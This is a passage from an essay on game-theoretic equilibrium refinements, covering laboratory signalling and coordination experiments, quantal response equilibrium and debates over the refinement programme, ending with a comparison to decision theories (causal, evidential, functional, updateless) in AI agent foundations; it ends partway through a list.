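Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt published a more damaging result for the intuitive criterion in 1992. Suehiro (末廣, 2007), in *シグナリング・ゲーム実験における均衡と均衡化*, a review of signalling experiments, describes their design. A worker, who is able with probability 2/3, chooses whether to get an education. An employer sees only this choice and offers a managerial or a routine job. In the game they called Game 1, the payoffs were as follows, with the worker's first:

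| | Managerial job | Routine job |
|---|---|---|
| **Less able, no education** | 140, 75 | 60, 125 |
| **Less able, education** | 100, 75 | 20, 125 |
| **Able, no education** | 120, 125 | 20, 75 |
| **Able, education** | 140, 125 | 60, 75 |

In one equilibrium, both types of worker get an education and a managerial job. In the other, both get the managerial job without an education, and they avoid education because employers would give an educated worker a routine job. The intuitive criterion rejects the second equilibrium. A less able worker receives 140 in it and could get at most 100 with an education, so employers should conclude that an educated worker is able.

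People played Game 1 in groups of eight for eight rounds, changing partners at random. In the early rounds, every able worker chose education and 79% of the less able did not. Suehiro points out that workers would choose this way if they thought both jobs equally likely with or without education. A less able worker would then expect 100 without education and 60 with it, while an able worker would expect 70 without it and 100 with it. Employers learned to reward education. Education then raised a less able worker's payoff from 60 to 100, and play settled on the equilibrium that the criterion accepts.

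Brandts and Holt then designed Game 3R, which has the same two equilibria, and the criterion again rejects the one without education. But in this game a less able worker gets 190 or 10 without education and 160 or 100 with it, depending on his job. If he thinks both jobs are equally likely, he expects 130 with education and 100 without it. For able workers, the same reasoning now favours no education.

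Two groups of 12 people played Game 3R for 12 rounds. In the first six rounds, 61% of able workers skipped education and 52% of less able workers chose it. Employers gave managerial jobs to 85% of uneducated workers and routine jobs to 55% of educated ones. Less able workers therefore had good reason to stop choosing education. In the last six rounds, 49 of 72 pairs reached the outcome that the criterion rejects.

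Brandts and Holt concluded that a theory of which equilibrium people reach should be "based on properties of the adjustment process". In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), they found that the equilibrium people reached also depended on the adjustment process in games where one equilibrium was sequential and the other was only Nash.

The same process can also lead to an equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion. In 1997 David Cooper, Susan Garvin and John Kagel studied a game in which a monopolist chooses among seven prices to discourage a competitor. Three of the game's seven sequential equilibria pass the criterion, and play reached one of them after about 48 rounds. According to Suehiro, players started with a naive choice and adjusted gradually, as in Brandts and Holt's games. Play that satisfies the criterion is therefore weak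 evidence that people reasoned as the criterion assumes.

Suehiro nevertheless denies that Game 3R refutes the criterion. The criterion concerns an equilibrium that everyone takes for granted and a move that nobody has seen, but employers in the experiment had plenty of experience with educated workers. Of the 16 educated workers who appeared in the last six rounds, 9 were less able, so a routine job was the employer's best reply on the evidence. This defence is sound, but it limits where the criterion applies, because in most real markets people have some experience of the moves that an equilibrium rules out.

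Learning can also support the intuitive criterion. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) gives a learning-based condition on equilibria and proves that every equilibrium meeting it also passes the criterion. Its model assumes that players are patient, know each other's payoffs and experiment deliberately. Students playing 12 rounds are unlikely to meet these assumptions.

*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* studied markets in which firms could burn money to signal their value to investors. The reasoning behind the criterion often predicted behaviour badly when another sequential equilibrium was better for everyone. Theorists had raised the same doubt about Spence's model of education.

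### Signals or first-mover advantage?

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993), tested forward induction with an outside option. Their coordination game had two pure equilibria, each giving one player 600 points and the other 200. Both players got nothing if they failed to match. Without the outside option, Player 1's preferred equilibrium occurred in 19% of 165 plays and Player 2's in 22%, and the players failed to match in the rest.

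With an outside option of 300, Player 1 has no reason to enter the game unless he expects 600. Among the pairs who went on to play, 90% reached his preferred equilibrium, as forward induction predicts. Player 2 should learn nothing when Player 1 turns down an option of 100, since Player 1 gets 200 even in his worse equilibrium, but offering that option still raised the share to 63%. Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for forward induction. They concluded that offering the option to one player had also made that player's equilibrium a focal point, an outcome that people expect because it stands out.

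In these games, forward induction favours the player who moves first, so a belief that first movers should win would produce similar results. *Forward induction and entry deterrence* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2007) separated the two explanations. An established firm, and then a newcomer, decides whether to prepay half the cost of producing. The two then choose simultaneously whether to enter a market. A firm gets 120 points if it enters alone, 60 if it stays out without prepaying, 30 if it prepays and stays out, and nothing if both enter. Because the newcomer prepays last, its payment is the clearer sign that it will enter, so forward induction favours the newcomer.

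Of the experiment's 108 participants, 72 played this version for 25 rounds. The established firm won the market three times as often as the newcomer. Prepayments affected who entered, so people partly understood the signal, but not well enough to overcome the advantage of going first. Reviewing earlier experiments, Brandts and colleagues judged that "the jury is still out" on forward induction. In one of those experiments, by Dieter Balkenborg, backward and forward induction implied different outcomes, and fewer than 20% of plays ended in the forward-induction outcome.

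Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested the money-burning argument in 2005. When they presented the game as a table, the player who could burn money gained no advantage. When they presented it as a sequence of moves, that player did gain an advantage, but the pattern again suggested that it came from moving first rather than from forward induction. The experiment also bears on invariance, because people played differently when only the description of the game changed.

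### Backward induction and coordination

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested backward induction in 1992 with the centipede game. Two piles of money start at 40 and 10 cents. The player whose turn it is can take the larger pile and leave the other player the smaller one, or pass, which doubles both piles and gives the other player the next turn. By backward induction, the first player should take the larger pile immediately.

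Students played in groups of 18 or 20 and met each partner only once. The first player took the larger pile immediately in 37 of 662 games, or about 6%. The share was 7% in the standard four-move version, 15% when McKelvey and Palfrey quadrupled the payoffs, and below 1% in the six-move version. In 23 games nobody took the larger pile, although the last player could have doubled their payoff by taking it. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that about 5% of people are altruists who always pass. Selfish players then have a reason to pass early, because their partner might be an altruist or imitate one.

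In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied how people select among equilibria. In seven groups of 14 to 16, 107 students each chose a number from 1 to 7. Each player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number in the group, minus $0.10 times their own number. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is, and refinements exclude none of these equilibria because anyone who deviates alone loses money. Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1, but someone who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

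Payoff dominance selects 7. In the first round, 31% of players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1, and the lowest number in every group was 1. Yet most pairs that stayed together across rounds reached 7, so the result depended heavily on group size.

In Charness's test of Aumann's objection, stag hunt players who sent a message before acting mostly coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while players who could not communicate generally ended up at the risk-dominant one. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a game in which payoff dominance and risk dominance select the same strategy, yet only half of the subjects chose it.

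### Quantal response equilibrium

In many of these failures, people respond to payoffs that should not matter in equilibrium. Mark Dean's lecture slides *Nash Equilibrium - Justifications, Refinements, Evidence* (2017) collect examples. In one, Player 1 chooses Low or High, and Player 2 chooses Low, High or Safe. They get 90 each if both choose Low and 180 each if both choose High. Safe gives Player 2 only 40, so some mixture of Low and High strictly dominates it. When experimenters raised Player 1's payoff for playing Low against Safe from 0 to 400, the share of Player 1s who chose High fell from 96% to 64%. Iterated dominance implies that the change should have had no effect.

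In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a rival to Nash equilibrium that fits such behaviour. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, costlier mistakes are less likely, and everyone correctly anticipates how often the others make them. In the most common version, player i chooses action a with probability

pᵢ(a) = exp(λ uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(λ uᵢ(b, p₋ᵢ)),

where uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ) is the expected payoff from a given the others' probabilities, and the sum covers all of player i's actions b. The parameter λ measures how precisely people respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows without limit, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. Trembles in Selten's theory vanish, but these mistakes remain and influence what other players do.

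Another of Dean's examples shows the difference:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Player 1 chooses Top half the time, because that keeps Player 2 indifferent, and Player 2 chooses Left with probability 1/8. The observed shares were about 96% for Top and 16% for Left. With λ = 0.04, quantal response equilibrium gives 84% and 25%. Its figure for Top is much closer than the Nash prediction because the payoff of 320 now directly raises Player 1's probability of choosing Top.

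Critics object that researchers usually estimate λ from the behaviour they want to explain, and can choose a new value for every game. In 2008 Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved that if theorists may also choose the distribution of the mistakes freely, the concept can match any behaviour in a single game. The formula above is more restrictive. In the example, no value of λ gives Top a probability above about 85%, so the formula cannot match the observed 96%. The concept is most informative when researchers estimate λ from one set of games and use it to predict behaviour in others.

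The formula can also be used to select an equilibrium, since in almost all games a continuous path leads from random choice at λ = 0 to a single Nash equilibrium. *DICE* (2026) proposes using the same kind of formula to make a group of language models settle on one equilibrium. This is a way to design cooperating systems, but it does not imply that rational players would choose that equilibrium.

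### Can data refute a theory of ideal players?

Defenders of refinements can reply that the theory describes players who are fully rational and know this about each other. Students who make mistakes, or expect others to, are not such players. Selten, who ran many experiments himself, kept theories of ideal rationality separate from theories of actual behaviour. In his 1978 paper on the chain-store paradox, he accepted the logic of backward induction but wrote that in the chain's position he would fight early entrants.

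The reply is logically sound, but it limits what the theory can offer. In McKelvey and Palfrey's standard four-move game, a first player who took the money at once earned $0.40. One who passed and took at the next opportunity would have earned about $1.06 on average, given how others played, so the rational advice is to pass. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had wanted a theory that also covered play against irrational people, and refinements do not supply one. Economists who use a refinement to predict what firms will do cannot rely on the reply, because their claim is about real behaviour.

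Theorists also relied on intuition about behaviour, often rejecting an equilibrium because it seemed implausible in an example. Experiments show that such judgements can depend on payoffs that a refinement ignores. Banks and colleagues distinguished a "logical" school, which seeks formal rules that pick one equilibrium in every game, from "intuitionists", who think plausibility varies too much between settings for any rules to capture it. Banks and colleagues thought their own results supported the intuitionists.

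For a purely normative concept, the most relevant evidence is a proof that its principles conflict or an example where its supporters reject its recommendation after reflection. An experiment could contribute if it tested reflective judgement instead of first reactions. Researchers could explain a refinement to players, check that they understood it, and tell them that everyone else had heard the same explanation. But if players then followed the refinement, that alone would be little evidence for it, because any Nash equilibrium is worth following once people expect others to follow it. Researchers could learn more by explaining two conflicting arguments, such as those for forward induction and for treating surprises as mistakes, and seeing whether players converged on one of them.

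Researchers who test language models on these games face the same problem when they decide which answer is correct. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) uses all 144 games with two strategies per player and strictly ranked payoffs. If a game has two equilibria and one is better for both players, the reference answer is the action from that equilibrium. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different developers and generations converge in competitive play but differ in how they cooperate. Its games include two stag hunts, in which hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player does so with probability above 2/3 in one game and 3/4 in the other. In both, hunting hare is wrong by payoff dominance but right by Harsanyi's 1995 theory.

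## Was the refinement programme a failure?

By Nash's standard, the programme failed, because it did not produce the unique rational prediction he had asked for. Researchers who need a correct answer for the stag hunt still have to choose between theories. Harsanyi and Selten came closest to providing one, but by 1995 they disagreed with each other.

Many theorists had a more modest goal. Myerson distinguishes refinement from selection in a 1991 textbook, which the blog post *Refinements and Selection* (2005) discusses. A refinement is meant to describe rational behaviour more accurately than Nash's definition does. Even the ultimate refinement could leave several equilibria in a game such as the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. On this view, it is still a problem that theorists disagree about which refinement is right, but not that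 several equilibria remain. Strategic stability has the strongest claim to be the ultimate refinement, but theorists who reject invariance need not accept it.

The economist Shaun Hargreaves Heap (2017), in *Game Theory*, judges the programme more harshly. He objects that it added considerations with no clear connection to the axioms of rational choice, such as risk dominance and payoff dominance, so rational players have no reason to rely on one rather than another. This is a sound criticism of attempts to select one equilibrium, but it applies much less to subgame perfection, which in the threat game requires only that Player 2 would maximise her payoff if her turn came.

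### What economists gained

Refinements became ordinary tools of economics. Game theory began as the specialty of a small group, as Samuelson (2005) recalls in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, and every economist now knows its basic ideas. Aumann wrote in 1987 that economists applied Nash equilibrium and its refinements more often than any other game-theoretic tool. *Explaining Games* (de Bruin 2010) finds that virtually every game theory textbook discusses refinements in detail. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Game Theory Too Much and Too Little* criticizes chapters that run from dominated strategies through Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection to trembling-hand perfection. Wolitzky's MIT course still taught the intuitive criterion, D1 and D2 in 2024, and economists routinely use the intuitive criterion in signalling models.

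The 1994 Nobel prize is further evidence of esteem for the refinement programme, but mainly for its early work, since Selten's two refinements were already 19 and 29 years old.

Bargaining shows what subgame perfection added. Suppose two people take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, and each refusal causes a delay that makes the dollar worth 10% less to both. Every possible division is a Nash equilibrium outcome, because each player can threaten to refuse anything below a chosen share. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein proved that subgame perfection allows only one division. If the person making an offer can expect a share v, the other can refuse and expect v in the next round, which is worth 0.9v now. The first person therefore offers 0.9v and keeps 1 − 0.9v. This must equal v, so v is 1/1.9, or about 53 cents. Economists could then calculate how impatience affects the division, which they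 couldn't do with Nash equilibrium alone.

Sequential equilibrium helped with Selten's chain-store paradox. A chain has shops in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one after another. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, 1 if it enters and the chain tolerates it, and −1 if it enters and the chain fights. The chain gets 2 if the competitor stays out, 0 if it tolerates entry, and −1 if it fights. By backward induction, the chain never fights and every competitor enters, although Selten would have fought the early entrants.

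In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, assumed a small chance that the chain was a type that always fights. Competitors cannot observe the type, so very few decisions begin a subgame and subgame perfection excludes little. Sequential equilibrium also restricts what competitors believe after they see a fight.

With two towns left and a 10% chance that the chain is the fighting type, an ordinary chain can neither always fight nor always tolerate entry in the first of them. It tolerates entry in the final town, so the last competitor stays out only if it thinks the fighting type is at least 50% likely. If an ordinary chain always fought in the earlier town, a fight would reveal nothing, the last competitor would enter, and fighting would be a waste. If it always tolerated entry there, a fight would prove that the chain was the fighting type, so an ordinary chain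 could lose 1 by fighting and gain 2 in the final town. It therefore fights with probability 1/9, which makes a fight equally likely to come from either type, since 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. After a fight, the last competitor stays out half the time, so the ordinary chain's expected gain equals its loss of 1 and it is willing to mix.

The total chance of a fight in the earlier town is 20%, double the chance of the fighting type. It doubles with each additional town left, until a fight is certain. If the chance of the fighting type is only 1%, the chance of a fight reaches 64% when seven towns remain. Competitors therefore stay out of the first 14 of the 20 towns.

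### De Bruin's case for failure

De Bruin criticises responses of this kind to the chain-store paradox as model-tinkering. The theorists wanted an aggressive chain and added an assumption that produced one, without showing that real firms have such doubts about each other. Physicists add air resistance to a model of falling objects, but they can demonstrate that air resistance exists. Kreps and Wilson had anticipated the criticism. They suspected that theorists could obtain almost any result by choosing the right small uncertainty, and said that game theory would not help them choose. In the chain-store game, for example, every competitor enters if the 1% type always tolerates competitors instead of fighting them. The assumption need not be arbitrary, however. McKelvey and Palfrey used a similar one to explain their centipede results, and they based their figure of 5% altruists on their subjects'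 behaviour.

De Bruin also accuses the programme of overmathematisation, in which mathematical concerns drive formal work at the expense of applications, and of introversion, in which theorists put technical problems inside the theory ahead of its links to behaviour or psychology. He contrasts two papers by Selten. In the 1965 paper, Selten studies an industry whose customers are slow to change suppliers, finds that Nash equilibrium gives unreasonable answers there, and introduces subgame perfection in little more than two pages. The 1975 paper opens with about six pages of definitions and mentions no economic application. De Bruin finds even less motivation from outside mathematics in Myerson's 1978 paper, and he traces the habit to Nash. Nash extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution for two-person zero-sum games to all finite games, and required a unique prediction, without explaining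 why economics needed either.

De Bruin thinks that epistemic game theory shared the refinement programme's goal, a complete account of strategic rationality, and came closer to it. Selten's argument against empty threats depends on unstated assumptions about beliefs. Player 1 must know Player 2's payoffs and know that she is rational, and her rationality must not depend on how play reached her. Epistemic theorists stated such assumptions formally and studied what followed from them. De Bruin judges both programmes by how well they describe ideally rational players, and does not argue that epistemic game theory predicts behaviour better.

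De Bruin's description of the papers is easy to check, but his explanation is less convincing. Mathematical motives did not make the results useless. Von Neumann dismissed Nash's result as trivial, yet it became the basis of the most widely applied tool in game theory. Selten's 1975 paper, which de Bruin calls entirely introverted, exposed the gap that sequential equilibrium later filled. The chain-store model needed that concept.

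Epistemic game theory did not produce a complete account of rationality either. It connects many assumptions to many solutions, and Aumann and Stalnaker disagreed even about what makes a player rational. De Bruin himself attributes part of its success to not requiring a unique outcome. Dropping that requirement was sensible, but it made the task easier. Epistemic theorists also shared the mathematical habits he criticises. For many of their theorems, they started from a solution concept and looked for beliefs that would lead to it, so these theorems do not show how a player would work out what to do.

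### Aumann's alternative standard

In *What is game theory trying to accomplish?*, Aumann (1985) argued that a solution concept should be "judged more by what it does than by what it is", and rejected the idea that one concept has to be right. The blog post *Aumann's survey* (2005) identifies this passage as his main claim. A concept succeeds if it reveals relationships and gives insight into social processes, even if its definition alone is not compelling. He compared the perfectly rational person to the unicorn and the mermaid, but thought that studying this mythical species still taught people something about real behaviour.

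He discussed four concepts in this spirit, including Nash equilibrium and the Shapley value, which divides the gains from cooperation according to what each player contributes on average. A theorist can use both without having to decide which is true, because they are used to answer different questions.

By this standard, the existence of rival refinements is not a failure. The standard also changes how they rank. Strategic stability has stronger axiomatic support, but sequential equilibrium has done more to explain reputation, even though it violates admissibility and invariance. *On the State of the Art in Game Theory*, an interview with Aumann (Albers, Güth and colleagues, 1997), reports that Selten commented on Aumann's paper, agreeing with some of its points and disagreeing with others.

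Dekel's *Discussion of "Foundations of Game Theory"* criticises the view that economists may simply adopt whichever solution concepts are useful. Economists do not accept an unexamined assumption in a model merely because it yields sharper predictions, and Dekel thinks they should not accept a solution concept for that reason either. In Spence's education model, for example, sequential equilibrium allows an outcome in which nobody gets an education, while the intuitive criterion selects one in which productive workers do and everyone is worse off. Banning education as a signal would change nothing in the first case and help everybody in the second. Both concepts give insight into signalling, but an economist advising on the ban has to know which one applies.

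An idea's usefulness also depends on how much work people have already put into it. Aumann defended utility maximisation on the basis of the theory it ties together, and dismissed Herbert Simon's alternative, that people settle for a good enough option, because economists had built little on it. De Bruin objects that the comparison was unfair because only utility maximisation had been fully developed. The same bias favours refinements already in the textbooks.

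A compromise is to keep several concepts but require a reason for using each one in a particular setting. Binmore and Dekel agreed on this, although they disagreed about much else. The idea is older than the refinement programme. In a 1957 passage that opens Dekel's discussion, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that "a unified theory for all non-cooperative games does not seem possible" and recommended working out which games each concept is plausible for.

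### How the field worked

A typical refinement paper started with a small game in which an accepted concept allowed an outcome that looked wrong. It then proposed a stricter definition, proved that every game had a solution under it, and compared it with earlier definitions. Selten's three-player game exposed a gap in subgame perfection, Myerson's extra strategy exposed one in perfection, and Gul's example exposed one in stable sets. Papers continued to follow this pattern long after the programme's peak. *Tenacious Selection of Nash Equilibrium* (Alioğulları and Barlo, 2016) defined a refinement based on how precisely players must anticipate each other, and proved that it always exists and that it neither implies perfection or properness nor follows from them.

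Counterexamples kept standards high by correcting mistakes by leading theorists, including Kreps and Wilson's claim about consistent beliefs. But intuitions about small games could not end the search, because when theorists disagreed about what was reasonable, each new example could support another definition. As a result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, in many games with several equilibria, each equilibrium could be justified by some published refinement. Theorists trying to choose an equilibrium therefore had to decide which refinement to use.

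These facts are easy to document, but whether academic rewards caused them is a matter of interpretation. Careers plausibly encouraged variety, because a new definition with an existence proof is enough for a paper, while a theorist who is content with an old definition has nothing to publish. But the form of the papers is only indirect evidence. To test the idea, historians would need to compare how referees and hiring committees treated new definitions and other work.

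Theorists who turned to other approaches gave intellectual reasons. At the Econometric Society's World Congress in 1990, Binmore called the foundations of game theory "a mess". He complained that refinements led to contradictory conclusions even though their inventors all called their assumptions reasonable, and he proposed modelling players as computing machines that reach an equilibrium step by step. In a book published the same year, Kreps, who had worked on both sequential equilibrium and the intuitive criterion, said non-cooperative game theory had succeeded in capturing competition over time and the effects of private information. He thought it was weakest at showing when equilibrium analysis applies and what to do when it does not, and suggested studying people with limited rationality who learn imperfectly from experience.

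In *Evolution and Game Theory* (2002), Samuelson identifies two questions behind the evolutionary work: whether to expect equilibrium play at all and, if so, which equilibrium. Work on refinements mostly assumed equilibrium play, but Banerjee, Weibull and Binmore point out in *Evolution and Rationality* (1996) that rationality alone does not guarantee it.

Dekel doubted that models of how players reach equilibrium would escape the contradictions, because these models also depend on intuitive assumptions. Later work supported his doubt, since evolutionary theorists soon had several plausible definitions of stability (described in the 2021 revision of the Stanford encyclopedia's article). Jeroen Swinkels proposed one of these definitions and later helped clarify the relation between proper and sequential equilibrium.

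Swinkels's career also shows that few people simply abandoned one programme for another. Selten founded an experimental laboratory in Bonn in 1984, four years before he and Harsanyi published their theory of selection. Mailath published a test for signalling games and an evolutionary model in 1993, then returned to proper equilibrium in 1997 with Swinkels and Samuelson. De Bruin acknowledges that several leading theorists contributed to both refinements and epistemic game theory. He reports that publications on refinements declined while epistemic work attracted more attention from the mid-1990s. The direction of this shift is credible, but its size is uncertain because he gives no counts.

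### Did later refinements achieve less?

The best evidence that successive refinements brought diminishing returns is how economists use them. Economists routinely use subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium but rarely use strategic stability in applied work, even when they accept the arguments for it. There is also mathematical evidence for some of the steps. Subgame perfection excludes empty threats in games with ordinary payoffs, whereas extensive-form trembling-hand perfection differs from sequential equilibrium only when payoffs are tied. In the experiments by Banks, Camerer and Porter, the simplest refinements also tended to predict behaviour best.

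But the decline was uneven. The intuitive criterion appeared in 1987, 22 years after subgame perfection and a year after strategic stability. Economists adopted it widely because it was easy to apply and excluded equilibria that sequential equilibrium allows. Ease of use may explain much of the pattern. A definition that requires checking every small perturbation will attract fewer users than one that requires a short calculation, whichever gives the better account of rationality. Early concepts also had more time to enter textbooks, and they dealt with the most obvious faults of Nash equilibrium, so later concepts had to address harder cases.

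Counting uses also undervalues results that limit what theorists can claim. *On the robustness of equilibrium refinements* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine, 1988) made economists ask whether they knew enough about a game to reject one of its equilibria. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that no rule that picks single equilibria could meet all their requirements, which explained why theorists had kept finding counterexamples to plausible definitions for 20 years. Neither result gave economists a simple new tool for predicting behaviour, but both came late in the programme, and the early definitions could not have supplied them.

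## Where does formal alignment theory look for one ideal agent?

Much of formal alignment theory can succeed without a canonical agent. In a debate protocol, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and theorists try to prove that the honest side can win under stated assumptions about the systems and the judge. The proof does not require an agreed definition of ideal rationality. Learning theory for neural networks studies how a network will behave on inputs that were not in its training data. Its results concern the networks people actually train, whether or not those networks are rational.

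The search for one ideal agent takes place in agent foundations, the study of how such an agent would choose, how it would reason about mathematics it has not had time to work out, and what it would believe about a world too complex for it to model. Much of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and on the online forum LessWrong. The interest in decision theory comes partly from a worry about self-modification. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference article, an AI system whose later choices conflict with its earlier plans has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky.

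### Two boxes and a lesion

Like the game theorists who refined Nash equilibrium, decision theorists have often proposed new theories because an old one seemed to go wrong in a small example. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give this version in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

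| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that she would be happiest to learn she had taken. Taking only one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box and leaves the $1,000.

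Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what her action causes, and nothing she does now can change what is in the box. If the box is full with probability q, taking it alone has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. A causal agent therefore takes both, since this strictly dominates taking one. The predictor usually foresees her choice and leaves the box empty, so she usually gets $1,000.

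Evidential theory has trouble with a different case. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. An evidential agent abstains if smoking would raise her estimate of her own risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point, although abstaining cannot protect her. A causal agent smokes. Some philosophers have adjusted evidential theory so that its followers smoke too, but agents who follow the adjusted theory also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

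Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule under which an agent would both leave the $1,000 and smoke. In their functional decision theory, the agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. The predictor has in effect computed the same function, so the prediction varies with the output, much as two unconnected calculators give the same answer to the same sum. The lesion involves no such computation, so the agent holds it fixed when comparing outputs.

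The same reasoning applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think exactly alike. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Two causal agents defect and get $1,000 each, while two functional agents cooperate because each expects the other to reach the same conclusion.

### Paying for outcomes that did not happen

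Causal and evidential agents both do badly in a case based on an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, causal and evidential agents both see nothing to gain by paying. They know this in advance and cannot promise honestly, so the driver usually leaves them behind. If the driver's errors are equally likely in both directions, they lose the equivalent of $990,000 on average, while a functional agent, who would pay, loses the equivalent of $10,990.

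Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a case in which the agent asked to pay has not even received a ride. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if she would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails and Omega will never return, so paying now only loses her $100. Before the toss, however, being someone who pays had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Causal and evidential agents refuse, although either would have agreed to pay if Omega had asked early enough.

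Shortly afterwards, Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what became updateless decision theory. An updateless agent does not revise her probabilities when she learns how the coin landed. She looks for the policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible observation, that was best according to her original beliefs, and then follows it. The four theories differ in what they hold fixed. Write x for what the agent has observed, a for an action, π for a policy and U for utility:

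- **Evidential:** choose a to maximise E(U | x, a).
- **Causal:** choose a to maximise E(U | x, do(a)), where "do" means changing the action and only what it causes.
- **Functional:** choose a to maximise E(U | do(F(x) = a)), where F is the agent's own decision function.
- **Updateless:** choose π to maximise E(U | π), then take the action π(x).

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Parfit's desert | Counterfactual mugging |
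|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | One box | Abstain | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay |
| **Causal** | Both boxes | Smoke | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay |
| **Functional** | One box | Smoke | Pay | Pay |
| **Updateless** | One box | Smoke | Pay | Pay |

The updateless answer to the smoking lesion problem assumes that the lesion does not depend on the agent's algorithm. Functional and updateless decision theory agree in all these cases, but their supporters disagree about how to determine what depends on a decision. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine intervening on a mathematical function. Dai preferred to treat the function's output as something the agent is uncertain about and condition on it, as evidential decision theory does.

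Dai's first version had its own problem case. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20. They also simulate what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The first version picked the best action for each observation separately, so an agent who thought her simulated self would choose $10 with probability above 2/3 would also choose $10. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, played by one agent against herself. Dai repaired the theory by having her choose the whole policy at once, which gives $20 in both cases. Two separate agents cannot do this, so they still have to select an equilibrium.

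Updateless reasoning also restores threats that Selten wanted to exclude. In the threat game, suppose Player 2 is updateless and Player 1 can predict her policy. If she plans to respond to a pass with (0, 0), he takes and she gets 5. If she plans to respond with (4, 1), he passes and she gets 1. She therefore adopts the threat, and would carry it out if he passed anyway. The LessWrong article accepts this and presents the rejection of subgame perfection as part of the theory's purpose. The two fields have similar debates, but they give opposite answers to the refinement programme's first question.

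### More problems than it solved

Many academic philosophers reject the new answers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) published his objections as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin an agent unless she pays $1, and she is certain that she will never face a similar situation again. An agent who follows functional decision theory refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls refusing insane, since she is already being blackmailed, but concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

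Schwarz also disputes the claim that functional agents do better. They do better on average over the situations their policy leads to, but worse than causal agents in a given situation. An agent who can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other gets more by taking both. Schwarz also argues that good behaviour doesn't require a new theory. In a version of the twins' dilemma with prison sentences, each twin serves 1 year if both stay silent and 5 if both confess. If only one confesses, that twin goes free and the other serves 10. A causal agent who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own never does worse by staying silent.

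Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of how an agent should reason about outputs its function does not produce. If the function in fact outputs "take one box", it is mathematically impossible for it to output anything else, yet the agent has to work out what would happen if it did. Ordinary logic cannot settle this, because anything follows from a false mathematical statement. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical.

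Dai became more pessimistic than they were. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that MIRI had presented its version as a clear advance when the real lesson was that decision theory had many more open problems than anyone had realised. He was no longer sure that updateless theory was even on the right track. His list has seven items:

- Some values depend on who one is. A person about to be copied may care equally about both copies, while each copy later cares more about itself. Updateless theory assumes such values away, but humans seem to have them.
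- Agents may race to commit themselves before others do, and being "first" can depend on how far each has reasoned. The obvious remedy is to ignore even the mathematical facts one has learned, but nobody knows how to make that work.
- Disputes about what to infer from one's own existence turn into differences in preferences, and it is unclear whether this is right or where the preferences come from.
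- A few causal agents can do better than the updateless agents around them.
- Game theory is generally more confusing for updateless agents than for causal ones.
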